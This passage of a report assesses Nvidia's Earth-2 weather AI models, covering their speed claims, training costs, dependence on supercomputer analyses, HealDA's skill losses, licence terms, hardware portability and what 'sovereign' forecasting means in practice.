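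The regional model also does more than CorrDiff. It advances the full three-dimensional state of the atmosphere through hundreds of short time steps per hour. CorrDiff produces four surface and radar maps without computing the full state or the steps in between. This saves computing for a user who wants only those maps. Someone who needs humidity at 3 km, or a state from which to start another forecast, still needs the regional model.

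The comparison also favours CorrDiff because its hardware is newer. The H100 dates from 2022, while Taiwan's forecasts ran on a Fujitsu design from the mid-2010s. But the comparison leaves out the regional data assimilation that feeds radar readings into Taiwan's model. This step multiplies the model's computing by 1.5 to 2, so including it would raise the speed-up to between 750 and 1,000. CorrDiff has no equivalent step, and Mardani and colleagues think this probably makes its results worse.

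The Israel Meteorological Service, which uses CorrDiff to make forecasts up to eight times a day, reports a much smaller gain. Its director says the Earth-2 models cut compute time by 90%, or a factor of ten, at a resolution of 2.5 km, compared with a physics-based model on a CPU cluster.

A 500-fold gain in one part of a system may produce only a tenfold gain overall. If CorrDiff did 90% of the original work 500 times faster and the remaining 10% took as long as before, the total time would fall to about 10% of the original (0.1 + 0.9/500 ≈ 0.102). The service has not published a breakdown, so this is only one possible explanation. For another service planning a budget, a factor of ten is the safer assumption because it comes from a forecast office rather than a test of one component.

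### What training costs

| Model | GPU-hours | Type of GPU | Time on eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3 | 81,920 + 7,680 | H100 + A100 | About 15 months |
| CorrDiff, Taiwan | 21,504 | H100 | 112 days |
| CorrDiff, United States, original program | About 5,000 | A100 | 26 days |
| CorrDiff, global climate projections | About 2,000 | – | 10 days |
| HealDA | About 1,600 | H100 | 8 days |
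| CorrDiff, United States, optimised program | Under 1,000 | – | Under 5 days |
| CorrDiff, most single countries, optimised program | About 100 | – | Half a day |

The FourCastNet 3 total covers three training stages: 1,024 H100s for 78 hours, 512 A100s for 15 hours and 256 H100s for eight hours. The last column is only for comparison here, because the final stage spread each ensemble member over 16 GPUs and would not fit on eight. Bonev and colleagues used two supercomputers, Nvidia's Eos and NERSC's Perlmutter. At $3 per GPU per hour, the H100 stages alone would cost about $250,000.

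Training uses a modest amount of energy compared with what the model can save. At 700 W per GPU, the H100 stages used about 57 MWh. By the estimate above, ECMWF's physics-based model uses that much energy to run about 53 ensembles of 50 members, or less than a month of forecasts at two a day. After the correction for grid spacing, the equivalent is more than 1,100 ensembles, or about a year and a half of forecasts. Other users can download the finished checkpoint without repeating the training.

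The CorrDiff figures seem to contradict each other, because Taiwan is far smaller than the United States but took four times as many GPU-hours. The cost of a training run depends on

GPU-hours = number of samples × seconds per sample / 3,600

Training the two Taiwan networks on 30 million samples took 21,504 GPU-hours, or about 2.6 GPU-seconds per sample. Nvidia later measured 0.374 seconds for training the unoptimised diffusion network on one map of the same size, about a seventh as long. The network's arithmetic therefore explains only a small part of the computing time for Taiwan. The 128 GPUs may have spent much of their time waiting for data or for each other.

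For the United States, the original program took 1.578 seconds per patch on an H100, so 5,000 hours would be enough for about 11 million patches. Nvidia used A100s, which are slower, so it probably processed fewer. The optimised program takes 0.062 seconds per patch on an H100. At that speed, 30 million patches, the top of the range that Nvidia considers typical, would take about 520 GPU-hours. "Under 1,000" is therefore credible, and a shorter run for a single country could plausibly take 100 to 200.

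Nvidia says the faster program makes these lower figures possible, but doesn't list completed runs with their accuracy. It also estimates that training on patches covering the entire planet would take under 3,000 GPU-hours. Nvidia's CorrDiff guide still gives the older figure of 5,000 GPU-hours and says that most of its example training runs used 64 A100s. One GPU is enough in principle if the model fits in its memory, but training may be extremely slow.

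The 2,000 hours for climate projections are for a different task, with 231 input fields and global maps five times as large as Taiwan's. Nvidia says in the same guide that small datasets take only tens of GPU-hours. These figures appear to cover a single successful run, so a team that has to try several sets of inputs, or retrain because the regression network overfitted, would need proportionally more.

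Even so, a weather service could train CorrDiff several times on one server for a few thousand dollars at the assumed price. An organisation without an archive of detailed maps would spend more on making one than on training the model.

### What still comes from supercomputers

Earth-2 moves much of the supercomputing to other organisations or to an earlier date. It enters the system in three places.

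FourCastNet 3 and HealDA were both trained on **ERA5**, a weather record that ECMWF makes with a physics-based model and makes available to anyone. The hourly data for FourCastNet 3's first training stage take up about 100 TB at 32-bit precision. A trained model can run without ERA5, but training a new global model or adding recent years of data requires it.

CorrDiff trains on detailed maps produced by a regional weather model. At 91.38 seconds per forecast hour, simulating Taiwan's three-year training period would keep all 928 cores busy for 28 days. Regional data assimilation could double that time. Taiwan's weather service already had the maps because it runs its regional model every day. If a service gave up its regional model after switching to CorrDiff, it would stop producing the data it needs to retrain CorrDiff.

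Each day's forecasts still depend on a supercomputer for their starting data. The GFS analyses that can start FourCastNet 3 and the GEFS forecasts that the US version of CorrDiff needs are free to download, but both come from a supercomputer. ECMWF's AI ensemble also starts from physics-based data assimilation.

Gupta and colleagues cite a 2018 ECMWF report in which producing the analyses used to start the ensemble took about an hour on roughly 1,800 computers. Data assimilation takes some 40% of the centre's operational computing, and that computing would still be needed even if AI did all the other work using none.

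A small country or company can therefore make forecasts without owning a supercomputer, but it still relies on public centres that own one. Earth-2 reduces each additional user's costs but doesn't replace the centres' analyses or the satellites, balloons and weather stations that supply data for them.

### How far HealDA removes the daily dependence

HealDA can estimate the starting state without a supercomputer. The estimate takes 70 ms on the GPU, and loading and preparing the data takes about 0.7 seconds. Nvidia compares "seconds on GPUs" with "hours on supercomputers", but HealDA makes a single state on a 100 km grid, while ECMWF makes a set of more detailed states that also express uncertainty.

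Gupta and colleagues measured the loss of skill by starting the same forecast models from HealDA and from ERA5 for dates in 2022. With HealDA, Microsoft's Aurora lost about 12 hours of useful lead time, FourCastNet 3 lost up to 12 to 18 hours, and FengWu, a Chinese model, lost 18 to 24 hours. A 12-hour loss means that a forecast for three and a half days ahead might be only as good as a four-day forecast started from ERA5.

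The ERA5 starting states in these tests were on the same 100 km grid as HealDA's, so the losses do not include the effect of the coarse grid, which adds up to about three hours compared with starting from full-resolution ERA5. Pangu-Weather was the exception, because it became unstable when started from any state on the 100 km grid, including ERA5's. It is therefore worth checking the first few forecast steps when pairing HealDA with an untested model.

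The loss also depends on the measure. FourCastNet 3 lost only 6 to 12 hours on one common test, which measures how long the forecast pattern stays well correlated with the real one. None of these tests started the model from the downloadable same-day GFS or ECMWF analyses that a real forecasting service would choose between.

HealDA is also less independent of physics-based forecasts than it first appeared. One of its datasets records how the atmosphere bends radio signals between satellites. Gupta and colleagues later found that the American weather agency's software had taken the temperature and humidity values in this dataset from a short physics-based forecast, not from measurements. Some of the satellite wind data also depend on such forecasts, for example to estimate the height of the clouds tracked to measure the wind.

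Gupta and colleagues retrained HealDA without these processed inputs. The errors in its starting states rose by 3–6% for most variables, and the forecasts lost another three to six hours. By one measure, the gap to forecasts started from ERA5 widened from 10 to 13 hours. Removing the inputs from the released checkpoint without retraining raises the errors by 10–20%. Retraining is therefore the better option for an organisation that wants complete independence, and it took about a tenth as much training as the original model.

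When run live, HealDA can start without the last three hours of observations it normally waits for. This raises the forecast's CRPS by about 3% and loses about three hours of lead time. For a service that needs its forecast quickly, starting three hours sooner can make up for that loss.

A satellite outage harms HealDA more than it harms a traditional system, which carries forward information from earlier observations through its previous forecast. HealDA uses only the latest 24 hours of observations. During gaps in the 2022 data, its errors rose by about 5–10% for most variables, with larger swings in geopotential.

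HealDA also provides only one starting state, so all ensemble members begin from it. FourCastNet 3's ensemble spread was almost identical whether it started from HealDA or ERA5, but its error was larger with HealDA, so the spread was too small relative to the error for much of the forecast.

A free analysis from ECMWF or the American weather agency is probably still the better starting point for most services. HealDA is more attractive to users who want a new forecast between the centres' six-hourly analyses, or a backup in case a download fails. It could also help research groups measure the value of a new instrument, because it can rerun a year of analyses in minutes without a supercomputer.

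A larger network alone probably won't close the remaining gap. Gupta and colleagues tried giving HealDA a previous forecast as an extra input, as traditional systems do, but this improved the starting states by only about 10%. They think the most promising remedy is to train on more data than the roughly 20 years of ERA5 they used. Longer physics-based simulations could supply that data, but would again need a supercomputer. As long as HealDA learns to reproduce ERA5, ERA5's accuracy largely limits how good HealDA's starting states can become.

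## How open is the stack?

Anyone can download most of Earth-2, change it and use it commercially without paying Nvidia. The software libraries and FourCastNet 3 have standard open-source licences. Atlas and HealDA come under Nvidia's own licence, which has more conditions. Users must join an Nvidia programme to get the US version of CorrDiff.

### What users can download

| Component | What is public | Licence | Training data | Training code |
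|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth2Studio | Code | Apache 2.0 | – | – |
| PhysicsNeMo | Code | Apache 2.0 | – | Contains the recipes |
| Makani | Code | Apache 2.0 | – | Contains FourCastNet's |
| torch-harmonics | Code | BSD 3-Clause | – | – |
| FourCastNet 3 | Weights | Apache 2.0 | ERA5, public | In Makani |
| CorrDiff, Taiwan | Weights | Apache 2.0 | Public, but for non-commercial use only | Recipe |
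| CorrDiff, United States | Weights, for programme members | NVIDIA AI Foundation Models Community License | GEFS and HRRR, public | Recipe |
| Atlas | Weights | NVIDIA Open Model License | ERA5, public | No recipe in the release notes |
| StormScope, United States | Weights | NVIDIA Open Model License or Apache 2.0 | American satellite and radar data, public | Recipe since March 2026 |
| HealDA | Weights | NVIDIA Open Model License | ERA5 and NOAA's observation archive, public | Experimental recipe since May 2026 |

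The table's entry for StormScope gives both licences that Nvidia lists for the Earth-2 family. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Nvidia said in January that it would license the whole family for commercial and non-commercial use.

On its open-source page, Nvidia argues that a model nobody can reproduce is "just a licensed black box" and says Earth-2 has open weights, data, recipes and evaluations. A group with enough GPUs could reproduce FourCastNet 3, but Atlas falls short of that standard. Nvidia says it trained the released version of Atlas on 16 TB of ERA5 data from 1980 to 2019, but anyone who wanted to repeat the training would probably have to write much of the program from the paper.

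### What the licences allow

Apache 2.0 lets a company build FourCastNet 3 into a paid product and keep its changes private. If the company passes the model on, it must include the licence and the existing notices. The permission is irrevocable for anyone who follows the terms. The BSD licence of torch-harmonics is similarly permissive.

The NVIDIA Open Model License, which Nvidia (2025) last revised in October 2025, also allows users to sell, change and redistribute the models. Users own the models they derive from Nvidia's, and Nvidia claims no rights in their forecasts. But the licence has conditions that Apache 2.0 lacks:

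- A user who sues anyone for copyright or patent infringement over a model loses the licence for that model. Under Apache 2.0, only a patent suit has a similar effect, and it ends only the patent rights.
- A user who disables a safety guardrail without a similar replacement loses the licence. This probably matters little for weather models.
- Users must follow Nvidia's separate Trustworthy AI terms.
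- Nvidia may change the licence to comply with laws and regulations. Users must then accept the new terms or stop using the model.
- Users must cover Nvidia's losses if their use of the model leads a third party to make a claim against Nvidia.

The last condition could matter to a weather service that issues public warnings, because the service might have to pay if a flooded business sued Nvidia over a missed warning. The entry *NVIDIA Open Model License Agreement 2025* in ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of software licences, categorises this licence as "Proprietary Free".

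Nvidia has begun to use a simpler licence for newer models. In May 2026 the Linux Foundation released OpenMDW 1.1, a permissive licence that covers a model together with its data, documentation and software (Linux Foundation, 2026). Nvidia planned to adopt it for four model families, not including Earth-2, but StormScope-Meteosat and a new European version of CorrDiff, released on 27 July, both use it. In August the Linux Foundation asked the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, to approve the licence (Dolan, *For Approval*).

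Nvidia (2026) also published a new licence in April, the NVIDIA Open Model Agreement, but the model cards for Atlas and HealDA name the older one. Because the terms change this often, an organisation should save a copy of the licence with each checkpoint it downloads.

### Different terms for each CorrDiff

Nvidia offers the Taiwan model's weights for direct download under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. The 98 GB training set is a subset of the Taiwanese weather service's proprietary data, and Nvidia distributes it under a Creative Commons licence that prohibits commercial use and the sharing of altered versions.

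A university can therefore train its own model on the Taiwan data for research. A company that wanted to fix the released model's narrow ensembles for a commercial service would need separate permission to retrain it on these data. It is legally unsettled whether trained weights count as an altered version of the data, so a university should also ask for permission before publishing a retrained model.

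Nvidia's documentation for the US model is partly out of date. The May 2026 edition of the CorrDiff guide still says that pretrained checkpoints come through Nvidia AI Enterprise, which is paid. But members of the Nvidia Developer Program, which is free to join, can also get access through the download page, *Earth-2 CorrDiff US*. Nvidia describes the model as ready for commercial use, but it comes under Nvidia's own community licence, and the container has a further agreement.

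The European version needs no membership. Nvidia's *cosmo-rea-downscaling* describes two models that turn ERA5 into maps with a grid spacing of 6 km or 2.2 km, imitating two German regional reanalyses. Their outputs include winds at several heights, which wind-farm planners need. Despite the CorrDiff name, the generative network produces the detailed map directly rather than a correction to the regression's output. Nvidia tested the models on data from 2016 and has promised scores, but the model card does not yet include any.

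The terms can also depend on where a user gets a model. FourCastNet 3's weights are under Apache 2.0, but Nvidia applies its product agreement and community licence to the ready-made container that runs the same model. A company that wants the fewest restrictions can download the weights and run them in Earth2Studio.

Earth2Studio's licence does not cover the models it loads from other developers. Nvidia tells users to make sure they have the right to use each model and dataset. Huawei, for example, forbids commercial use of Pangu-Weather's weights, even though Earth2Studio can run them with the same few lines of code as FourCastNet 3.

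### Was Earth-2 the first fully open stack?

In January 2026, Nvidia called Earth-2 "the world's first fully open, accelerated weather AI software stack". The best argument for that claim is that Earth-2 covers every step from observations to local detail. Neither ECMWF nor Google offered a comparable open set.

However, ECMWF had already released the weights of its AIFS models and the code of Anemoi, a framework it develops with European national weather services. Anemoi has tools for preparing data and for training and running models, and some of these services have used it to build detailed regional models. The code is under Apache 2.0 and the AIFS weights are under CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use as long as users give credit. Anemoi also runs on GPUs, so being "accelerated" does not distinguish Earth-2 from it.

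Google's open models cover less of the forecasting chain than Nvidia's, but their terms are simple. Google offers the code for WeatherNext 2, WeatherNext Gen (its name for GenCast) and WeatherNext Graph (GraphCast) under Apache 2.0, and the other materials, including the weights, under CC BY 4.0. A company accepts fewer conditions to use WeatherNext 2 than to use Atlas. Google's list has no models for data assimilation, nowcasting or downscaling, and it omits the newer WeatherNext 3. The list includes model code, weights and demonstration notebooks, but no training recipes like Nvidia's.

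The words "fully open" were also premature in January, because HealDA's weights and the training recipes for StormScope and HealDA were not yet available. Nvidia's definition of the stack includes the ECMWF, Microsoft and Google models that Earth2Studio can run, so part of Earth-2's breadth comes from other developers. Nvidia can reasonably claim to offer the broadest open set of weather AI tools, but ECMWF had a better claim to the first open framework for training and running a global AI forecast.

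### Can it run without Nvidia hardware?

Neither Apache 2.0 nor the NVIDIA Open Model License requires Nvidia hardware, but Nvidia supports and tests the models only on its own GPUs. HealDA's model card lists tests only on the H100, while Nvidia's *Earth-2 FourCastNet 3* (2025) lists tests on the A100, H100 and L40S. The L40S has 48 GB of memory, less than the 60 GB specified in Earth2Studio's documentation, but because Nvidia lists it as tested, a user who already owns one could try it before buying a larger GPU.

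All these models use PyTorch, which also runs on ordinary CPUs and AMD's GPUs. The difficulty in running them without Nvidia's GPUs comes from the specialised routines that Nvidia has added for speed.

**FourCastNet 3** can in principle run without a GPU, using the CPU version of torch-harmonics, but much more slowly. Nvidia's ready-made GPU versions of the library all use CUDA, its GPU programming system. The spherical harmonic transforms consist of standard PyTorch operations and should be fairly easy to move to an AMD GPU. But most of the network's blocks use local convolutions, which have custom CUDA routines that a user would need to replace.

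The original CorrDiff should be the easiest to move to non-Nvidia hardware, because its U-Nets mostly use ordinary convolutions. The user would have to turn off Nvidia's Apex routines. In Nvidia's tests, the changes that relied on Apex made training about 1.6 times faster, so training without them might be slower by roughly that factor.

Atlas, StormScope and the European CorrDiff use neighbourhood attention, in which the network combines each point with those around it. The European model does this with NATTEN, a library whose fastest routines are for Nvidia GPUs. All three models may run more slowly on other hardware, so their speed is worth measuring there first.

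Training a global model makes a centre more dependent on Nvidia. The GPUs that trained FourCastNet 3 exchanged data through NCCL, Nvidia's communications library. AMD has an equivalent that works with PyTorch, but a centre would have to test the whole program on its own machine. This doesn't matter for most regional services, because they would train only CorrDiff.

### The Hugging Face purchase

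On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, the site that hosts Atlas, StormScope and HealDA, for about $12.93 billion. Huang (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, promised in the blog post *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the site would stay open to models from every developer and that users would not need Nvidia hardware, but the post is not a binding contract with the site's users.

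The purchase changes little for Earth-2's own models. Nvidia already decides which versions to publish and on what terms, and it hosts FourCastNet 3 and the older CorrDiff models in its own catalogue. The effect on competitors could be greater. ECMWF publishes AIFS on Hugging Face, so once the purchase is complete, Nvidia will own the site that distributes a rival's model. Google keeps its weights in its own cloud storage.

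Earth2Studio normally downloads a checkpoint the first time a user loads the model. A service that relies on the model every day should keep its own copy, so that a change or failure at the download site cannot stop its forecasts.

### What "sovereign" forecasting means

Nvidia says organisations can use Earth-2 to build "sovereign" predictions that they "fully own and control". Much of this is true. A weather service can run the models on its own machines, keep confidential data in-house, choose when to make forecasts and decide who sees them. It owns the CorrDiff weights it trains on its own data. If Nvidia stopped developing Earth-2, the service could keep using the versions it had already downloaded.

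Atlas and HealDA give a foreign government less control. Their licence falls under US federal and Delaware law, requires users to follow US export and sanctions rules, and specifies that disputes go to courts in Santa Clara County, California. If those export and sanctions rules changed, Nvidia could change the licence, and a service that could not accept the new terms would have to stop using the models. Some public bodies may also be unable to accept a foreign court's jurisdiction or an open-ended promise to cover Nvidia's losses.

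A service can avoid these terms by using FourCastNet 3 for the global forecast and training its own CorrDiff with PhysicsNeMo. All the Nvidia code and weights it needs are then licensed under Apache 2.0 or BSD. This loses little accuracy, since FourCastNet 3 did at least as well as Atlas in the one direct comparison. AIFS and WeatherNext 2 are alternatives with similarly simple terms.

A service cannot be fully independent under any licence, because it still needs starting states or observations from public weather centres and replacement GPUs from a supplier that must obey US export controls.
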